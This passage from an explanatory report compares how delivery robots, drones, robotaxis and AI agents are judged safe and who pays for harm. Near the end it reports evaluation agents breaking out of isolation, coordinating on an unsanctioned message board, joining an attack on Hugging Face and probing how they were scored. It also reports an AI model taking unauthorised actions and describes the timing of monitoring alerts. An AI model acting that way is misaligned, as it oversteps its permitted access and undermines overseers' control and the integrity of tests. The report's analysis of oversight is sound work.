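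She is also suing under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless, but she has to show that the robot's software or sensors were defective and unreasonably dangerous. That can be hard, because a robot that reverses to get around an obstacle may be working as designed. Starship could also argue that strict liability is meant for companies that sell products, whereas it uses its robots to provide a service.

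If one of the Amazon drones that switched off their motors over Oregon had hit somebody, the injured person would have had an easier case. A drone that cuts its power at 217 feet is plainly defective, and a lawyer could also argue that Amazon was negligent in leaving off the squat switches.

In the US, New Jersey, Delaware and Minnesota make an aircraft's owner liable for injuries on the ground even if nobody was negligent, except where the victim's own negligence contributed. In most other states, the victim has to prove negligence or a defect. The three states' statutes come from a 1922 model law that many states adopted and most later repealed. They predate delivery drones, so a drone's owner might dispute whether they apply.

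Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, broke his shoulder and injured his head when a robot delivering for Uber drove into his path, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026). If a delivery drone had fallen on him, its owner would probably owe him compensation without proof of fault. Because it was a ground robot, he has to show that Uber or the robot's maker, Avride, was careless or that the robot was defective.

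### Why so few claims are public

News 12's headline in May 2026 had Shannon already suing, but the Miami Herald reported that month that his lawyer, Adam Lederman, had not yet filed. Two months later, Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, still described him as planning to sue. Lederman thought this might be the first reported serious injury from a delivery robot, although the injury Perez alleges happened more than two years earlier. (Shannon may also be the cyclist in the unreliable OECD entry, whose injuries were similar.)

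Many incidents probably never become claims. In April 2026 an Avride robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind in Philadelphia and scratched her. She spent about half a day making about ten phone calls to report it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Pennsylvania requires operators to report incidents to its transport department within 24 hours. Avride did so, and its report was the first the department had received. The federal agency for road vehicles told the newspaper that sidewalk robots were outside its jurisdiction, and Avride publishes no totals of incidents or complaints.

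Companies can also settle privately. A Starship employee asked the police for Perez's contact details so he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes", according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. Serve processed a claim for the Chicago man who needed stitches, and Amazon paid to repair the cable in Waco. Such settlements can be fair to the people involved, but they leave no court record that outsiders could use to count injuries.

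### $100,000 of insurance and a $1.4 million injury

At least six US states require sidewalk robot operators to carry $100,000 of liability insurance, but they apply the figure differently. The Code of Virginia requires $100,000 for damage from all of an operator's robots combined, as do statutes published by the Florida Senate and the New Hampshire General Court (2022). Pennsylvania Statutes' *§ 8519 — Insurance and liability* applies the figure to each incident, and the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 20-175.18. Insurance* (2020) applies it to each claim. A lawyer told KYMA that Arizona requires $100,000 "on each robot", but the Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires only a policy of at least that amount.

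Cities require more insurance. San Francisco Public Works requires $1 million in coverage. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) require $1 million per accident, plus a $1 million umbrella policy, which pays once the main policy reaches its limit.

In Europe, Regulation (EC) No 785/2004 requires operators of aircraft under 500 kg to insure for at least 750,000 special drawing rights (about $1 million) per accident. For drones under 20 kg, such as Wing's, the requirement depends on the country. In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 does not require liability insurance. The Department of Transportation sets minimums for air carriers, and the lowest, for air taxi operators, are $75,000 per injured person and $300,000 per accident. Whether these minimums apply to a delivery company depends on the kind of authority it holds.

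The table applies some of these minimums to an accident like the one in Tallinn, where up to nine bus passengers were hurt.

| Where | Minimum cover | Most that each of nine people could get from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Florida, New Hampshire | $100,000 for all robots combined | $11,000 |
| Pennsylvania | $100,000 per incident | $11,000 |
| North Carolina | $100,000 per claim | $100,000 |
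| San Francisco | $1 million | $111,000 |
| Los Angeles | $2 million per accident, with the umbrella policy | $222,000 |
| EU, aircraft under 500 kg | about $1 million per accident | about $111,000 |

A single serious injury can use up most of these sums. The Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.7 million in 2024 and preventing a serious injury at 10.5% of that, or about $1.4 million. That figure measures what people would pay to avoid the risk, so a court award could be much lower or higher. The robotaxi company Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian dragged by one of its cars.

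Thirty-eight states have rules on liability cover for self-driving cars, and the highest minimum is $10 million (Smith, 2026, *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*). A slow robot weighing roughly 100 pounds needs less cover than a car. But Pennsylvania sets the same $100,000 minimum for a small robot as for one weighing 550 pounds.

These insurance minimums don't limit what a court can award, so a rich company has to pay anything above its coverage itself. The minimums matter most for small operators. Serve had about $240 million in mid-2026, but a start-up with a few robots and a $100,000 policy might have almost nothing else to pay with.

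### Has liability held deployment back?

The clearest case comes from Kansas, where Governor Laura Kelly vetoed a bill in April 2022 to allow delivery devices that Amazon wanted to operate on the state's pavements. She called the bill's minimum liability provisions "ambiguous and unclear in their application", according to The Lawrence Times' *Kelly pulls plug on electric delivery devices* (2022). The bill, the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 161*, set the minimum at $500,000, five times the usual figure. Liability was only part of the reason for the veto, as Kelly also objected that the bill didn't make clear who would enforce the rules. Her criticism of the drafting isn't evidence that Amazon feared lawsuits or couldn't get insurance.

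Most of the other evidence suggests that liability did little to slow the companies. Serve and Coco both operate in the Los Angeles area, even though the city's insurance minimum is ten times that of most states. Serve told investors that complying with laws had no material effect on its results. Governing's *Lawmakers Should Allow Sidewalk Delivery Robots to Stay* argues that insurance rules "do not present a roadblock", but it is an opinion piece that only asserts this. An insurer's refusal to cover a fleet would be much stronger evidence, and would point the other way, but insurers and operators normally keep refusals and premiums confidential.

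A rough calculation also suggests that an established operator can afford to compensate people. If Starship's robots had caused one serious injury in their first 10 million deliveries, costing $1.4 million, that would be 14 cents per delivery. Using the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate raises this to about 66 cents. Compensation and legal fees would have to reach about 20 times the 14 cents to cancel Starship's claimed saving over human riders.

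A new company can't make that calculation. If its fleet has driven 100,000 miles without a serious injury, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above three per 100,000 miles. At two miles per delivery, injuries at that rate would cost $84 per delivery. Similar robots elsewhere have done far better, so no insurer would take that figure literally, but it would have to rely on their record instead of the company's own. Insurance is therefore most likely to slow small companies with unusual machines, though public evidence of this is lacking.

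### The new EU rules on software and evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market or first use commercially after 8 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. Other older products stay under the 1985 rules, so for several years two identical robots on the same pavement could fall under different rules. The passengers in Tallinn can't use the new directive, because their accident happened six weeks before it takes effect.

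Injured people still don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that a defect caused them damage. The directive counts software as a product in its own right. It also covers companies that build a machine for their own use, so a European operator in Starship's position couldn't avoid liability by arguing that it never sold the robot.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first marketed the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the manufacturer still controls these. The update that gave Amazon's drones a false altitude reading is the kind of defect the directive is meant to cover. A company that knew its robots misread the signals at one junction could also be liable for not fixing the software.

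A manufacturer still has an important defence if, throughout the time it controlled the product, scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A robot maker might have tried this defence after the first crash into a glass bus shelter, but it would be much harder to argue after the second.

If claimants show that their case is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

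The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Such rules would help Perez less because American lawsuits already allow extensive discovery, while many European countries have offered claimants far less.

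The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so a wheelchair user who has to turn back because of a stopped robot has no claim under it. It applies to manufacturers and suppliers, but not to a business that buys a robot without defects and supervises it badly. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped in some of those cases by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims of careless operators still depend on each country's negligence law.

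### Can liability replace a threshold?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making companies pay for harm with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works well when the company knows more about its risks than a regulator does. This is usually true of delivery machines, because the operator has the camera footage and near-miss records and can decide whether a better sensor is worth the money without persuading an official.

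Suppose a robot fleet causes ten serious injuries a year at $1.4 million each, or $14 million in total. A sensor that costs $5 million a year would prevent half of them. If the company pays for every injury, the sensor cuts its payments by $7 million, so it buys the sensor even if no regulator sets a maximum failure rate. Payments also grow as the fleet grows, whereas a limit per flight hour allows more deaths as the hours increase. And the company can launch before it has millions of miles of evidence, because it pays for the harm it causes.

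In the same example, liability wouldn't persuade a company with only $2 million to lose to use the sensor, because preventing injuries could save it at most $2 million. The directive allows but doesn't require EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, and such a scheme would pay the victims without making the company more careful. Raising the minimum insurance requirement would help more, because the insurer would then have a reason to charge less for a fleet with the sensor.

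Even a rich company might not buy the sensor if too few injured people claim. The sensor costs $5 million, and it would save the company only $3.5 million if half the injured people recovered their losses. The company would have to be paying about 71% of the cost of injuries for the sensor to pay for itself. Given how hard Gordon-Washington found it just to report a scratch, 71% seems optimistic for minor injuries, though people with broken bones are more likely to hire a lawyer.

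The harms that disability groups describe would almost never reach a court, because nobody sues over a two-minute wait, even if it happens every day. One solution is fixed damages, which Illinois uses for violations involving biometric data. Coco and Serve face lawsuits there over measurements of customers' faces and hands, according to Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026). Illinois sets damages of at least $1,000 for a negligent violation, so people can sue together without showing a financial loss. A city could set a much smaller fixed payment for each blocked pavement and use the robots' logs to count the blockages. Los Angeles already makes operators cover claims against the city that a robot's position broke disability law, and takes a bond of $100 per robot to pay for removing badly parked ones.

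Evidence can also be a problem when the company's software made the decision. The Machine Record reports that in Tallinn, the bus company alleged that the robot left before the police arrived, while Starship said its telemetry showed that the robot stayed beside the road for several minutes. Starship holds that telemetry, and negligence is especially hard to prove in such a case because a claimant has to show what a careful company would have done differently. Strict liability avoids much of this difficulty because the claim depends less on why a drone fell.

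Lawsuits are also slow. Perez's case became public almost three years after she fell, and Starship kept expanding in the meantime. A regulator with a safety threshold can ground a fleet after a few failures, before anyone has won in court.

A regulator's rules can also make a defect easier to prove in court. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. One robot's log can show that it broke a speed limit, but one crash is weak evidence that a fleet broke a limit on its failure rate. If the limit is one crash per 10,000 flight hours, a fleet exactly at the limit still has a 39% chance of at least one crash in its first 5,000 hours. Someone hit by a drone from a fleet that meets the limit can still claim compensation if the drone was defective, because obeying a safety rule excuses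 the manufacturer only when the rule itself caused the defect.

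## Robotaxis: safer than a human driver, and the loss of Cruise's permit

Driverless taxis can do far more damage than delivery drones or sidewalk robots. A two-tonne car at 25 miles per hour has about 125,000 joules of kinetic energy, nine times as much as a Zipline drone at cruising speed. Even so, US regulators let the cars onto public roads without setting a maximum crash rate, and researchers have compared them with human drivers instead. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does very well in that comparison. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors (GM), without citing a crash rate.

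### Building a human baseline

Crash records for robotaxis and for human drivers cover different sets of crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that human drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone.

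In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports one at a time. They began with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or had a human driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

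Waymo's researchers count only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which both people and companies are more likely to report. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Both groups publish a human rate for the same cities, so we can check how much these choices matter. The third column raises the IIHS rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

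| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Raised for unreported crashes | Waymo's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two baselines agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times higher, probably because of the roads each group chose. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo used only the city and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Waymo's choice better matches the roads its cars use, but much of its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on that choice. Compared with the IIHS rate, its cars' injury rate there would be 64% lower with the correction for unreported crashes and 47% lower without it.

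The human baseline also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes every 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, American drivers had about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

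It is harder to settle which drivers to compare robotaxis with. Both groups use everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right baseline for measuring what robotaxis do to road safety today, but it is less useful for judging whether they drive as well as a good driver. Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for them.

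### What the comparisons found

In the IIHS study, Waymo cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The table also gives Waymo's own figures and the results of an insurance-claims study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo.

| Study | Driverless miles | What it counts | Reduction compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes a reasonable person would report | 68% (95% interval 60–75%) |
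| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Injury claims | 92% |

The serious injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

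Waymo's cars do best where drivers have to judge other people's movements. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and hurt pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with an expected 93. The reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, at about half. IIHS found that Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than people did, but its evidence that other drivers hit them from behind less often is weaker. The IIHS sample includes only three crashes with cyclists, too few to draw any conclusions about them.

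Waymo employees wrote the papers behind the company's figures, including a peer-reviewed one on 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues (2025). The best reason to believe the result is that IIHS, which is independent, also found a large reduction in crashes. But IIHS had to use the mileage Waymo publishes too. No US rule requires robotaxi companies to disclose their miles, and Waymo's competitors mostly don't. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

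Empty cars also make injury rates harder to compare. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from every US operator with police-reported human ones and found that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo has a good reply, which is that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars can't explain that drop, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

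The results apply to Waymo's cars in the cities where they have driven, which get little snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, still wants credible data on claims and repair costs before its members charge different rates for automated miles.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

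In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

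Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them in the first half of that year. At that pace, it must have passed RAND's figure in early July and would be near 360 million by early December.

Waymo hasn't passed RAND's test, though, because the test allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the death counts because the human death rate includes deaths no matter who caused the crash. A test that allows one death requires about 435 million miles, which Waymo could reach in spring 2027 if nobody else dies in a crash involving one of its cars.

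RAND's rate is also a poor match for city streets, because it covers every kind of road. IIHS counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June. By Waymo's figures, only about three of their crashes caused a serious injury or a death, so at most about three were fatal. If only one was, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none about 2% of the time. It would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't publish the number of fatal crashes separately, and it says it hasn't driven far enough to compare death rates.

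A robotaxi company, like a drone operator, can't gather this much evidence before it releases its machines. Waymo checks each new version of its software against its own acceptance criteria before release, then uses the crash comparisons to see whether those checks worked. RAND has argued that waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths, because cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent crashes in the meantime and improve as they drove. This argument holds only if the cars are already safer than human drivers when the company releases them.

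### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide two days later, and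 in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the full video, but a bad internet connection interrupted it and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month, citing the time and money needed to expand it.

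Cruise's average safety record doesn't explain the loss of its permit. IIHS lacked the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for the company, but we can make a rough estimate. Cruise reported about 5 million driverless miles, mostly in San Francisco. The IIHS data include two driverless Cruise crashes with a serious injury, about as many as Waymo's baseline for human drivers in San Francisco would predict over that distance. Cruise may therefore have been about as safe as a local driver on serious injuries, although two crashes are too few to rule out a rate several times better or worse.

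Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a body of state safety officials, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that data over millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video". He is right if the event is bad luck, but the Cruise crash exposed a design fault. Every car in the fleet ran the same software and could have dragged someone in the same situation. No rate calculated beforehand would have revealed the fault. A regulator that waited for a second case would have learned very little and risked another person's life.

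I think the misreporting was even more serious. Every comparison in this section relies on companies' own accounts of their crashes. Jang found that even a language model told to judge who hit whom from the points of contact tended to follow the operator's wording. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the driverless car did the hitting, but the model reached the same conclusion in only seven. If a company leaves the worst part out of a crash report, the regulator can't trust the average either. California could have tolerated an uncertain crash rate, but it couldn't check one if it couldn't believe the reports.

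### The British standard

Britain has written a higher human standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with them than without. British traffic law similarly defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Drunk and distracted drivers don't meet that standard, so their crashes don't make it easier for a self-driving vehicle to meet. Europe's limit for drones instead accepts the risk that aviation already imposes.

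The Act contains no crash rate, so somebody still has to define the phrase in measurable terms. If the IIHS result held in Britain, a careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average one to do better than a Waymo. Careful drivers might be that safe, but nobody has the mileage data to check. Simulation is one alternative. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations depend on how realistically the other vehicles behave, and Waymo built them itself.

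Britain's Act also addresses Cruise's second failing by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured.

The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it brought forward small pilots of taxis without safety drivers to spring 2026. In 2026 Waymo still described London and Munich as its first planned deployments in Europe.

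### Blocked ambulances and passed school buses

In July 2026, NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the cars' makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). The same month, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars get in the way (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*). San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September.

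Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so a Waymo that holds up an ambulance doesn't raise the crash rate, even if the patient dies. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes Waymos that ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the Fourth of July, which didn't raise the rate either. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back freeway traffic while officers cleared debris. The officers closed the gap, so there was no crash to count.

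Recalls also address faults that don't show up in crash rates. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The cars hadn't hit any children, but a car that doesn't stop for a school bus could kill one, and Waymo could recall the software before that happened.

California has since adopted a rule that penalises a company if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The limit is easy to check, but it seems far too long. A delay of a few minutes can kill someone whose heart has stopped, so the rule would leave most dangerous delays unpunished.

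Waymo's safety record still counts in its favor despite these disputes. The company estimates that it has avoided about 55 crashes with a serious injury or death, and the reports from 2026 mostly describe delays and close calls. But the people who benefit from fewer crashes are not the ones waiting for a blocked ambulance, so a city can reasonably demand that a company fix the blockages even if total harm has fallen. To measure the problem, regulators would have to count blockages per emergency scene the cars encounter rather than per mile.

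## What decides whether an AI agent is released today

An AI agent can write and run code, send emails or change a customer's database, and its maker can offer it to millions of people on launch day. In the United States and the European Union, no regulator has to approve it before release. The company that built the underlying model makes that decision, mainly by testing whether the model can do certain dangerous things. Neither the companies' safety frameworks nor the laws that apply to them set a maximum failure rate comparable to Europe's limit of one death per million flight hours.

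### Thresholds for what a model can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which describe things a model can do that would be dangerous without safeguards. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | Who decides |
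|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known weapons, help with new ones, the ability to sabotage its developer or other critical users, and automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "High" capability before release, "Critical" capability during development too | OpenAI, on the advice of a group of its own leaders |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", plus lower "tracked" levels since April 2026 | Google, by internal judgement |

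These thresholds resemble the energy caps on small drones, since both are based on how much damage a machine could do, not how often it goes wrong. But a drone that exceeds its cap needs FAA certification, while a model that crosses a threshold needs only safeguards that its developer considers adequate.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For one rated Critical, it must do so during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model rated Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release, and a later version, GPT-6.2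 Astra, became generally available in November.

"Sufficiently minimized" has no numerical definition. Anthropic also expresses its conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as "very unlikely" and the company's defences as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment occurs. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. Google DeepMind has a similar problem. The company says its process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

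Anthropic has one numerical threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the difference. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

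That number has been hard to apply. Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unredacted report that the company's own figures implied 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't check that forecast because Anthropic hasn't published it. The number measures the speed of research, not how often an agent causes harm.

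### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic's earlier policies tied capability levels to safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

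Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither situation is likely to arise often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom be sure of a long lead. A single careless competitor rules out the second situation.

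Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The concern is reasonable, but any company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases high-risk AI, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The FAA's rules bind every drone company, so one can't skip the flight test just because a competitor has.

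Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since February. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and its shares rose about 7% on the news. The company may have given up less than it seemed to in February, but outsiders can no longer tell from its policy when it will stop.

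Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei would like a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). As Lotz and Nolan describe it, the waiting period has a length but no list of failures like the one that can end the FAA's durability test.

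### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

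A condition on release could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during testing. When Amazon's drones crashed at its Oregon test range, they fell on empty land, but OpenAI's containment failed and its test reached an outside company.

The case could also be counted as 700 failures or as one, just as the two Amazon drones that hit the same crane could be counted as two failures or one. Counting it as one is better for estimating how often such events start, because the agents influenced each other. But the number of agents involved matters for severity, and a failure rate per agent wouldn't show that they acted together.

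OpenAI paused much of its research computing after the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for two weeks it stopped training the latest models it planned to release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a set capability level use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

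Under the new system, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour, which is a long time for software that can take many actions a minute.

Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

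The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Some lawyers think the EU's research exemption may cover tests like these. As with Cruise, the authorities had no failure rate to consult and reacted to particular events and to how the companies had prepared for them.

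### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to asking for a numerical safety threshold. Companies can use its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But each company chooses its own levels and can define them by what a model can do, without estimating how often harm will occur. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and to fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

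California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) published one document in May to cover both the California law and the European code. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

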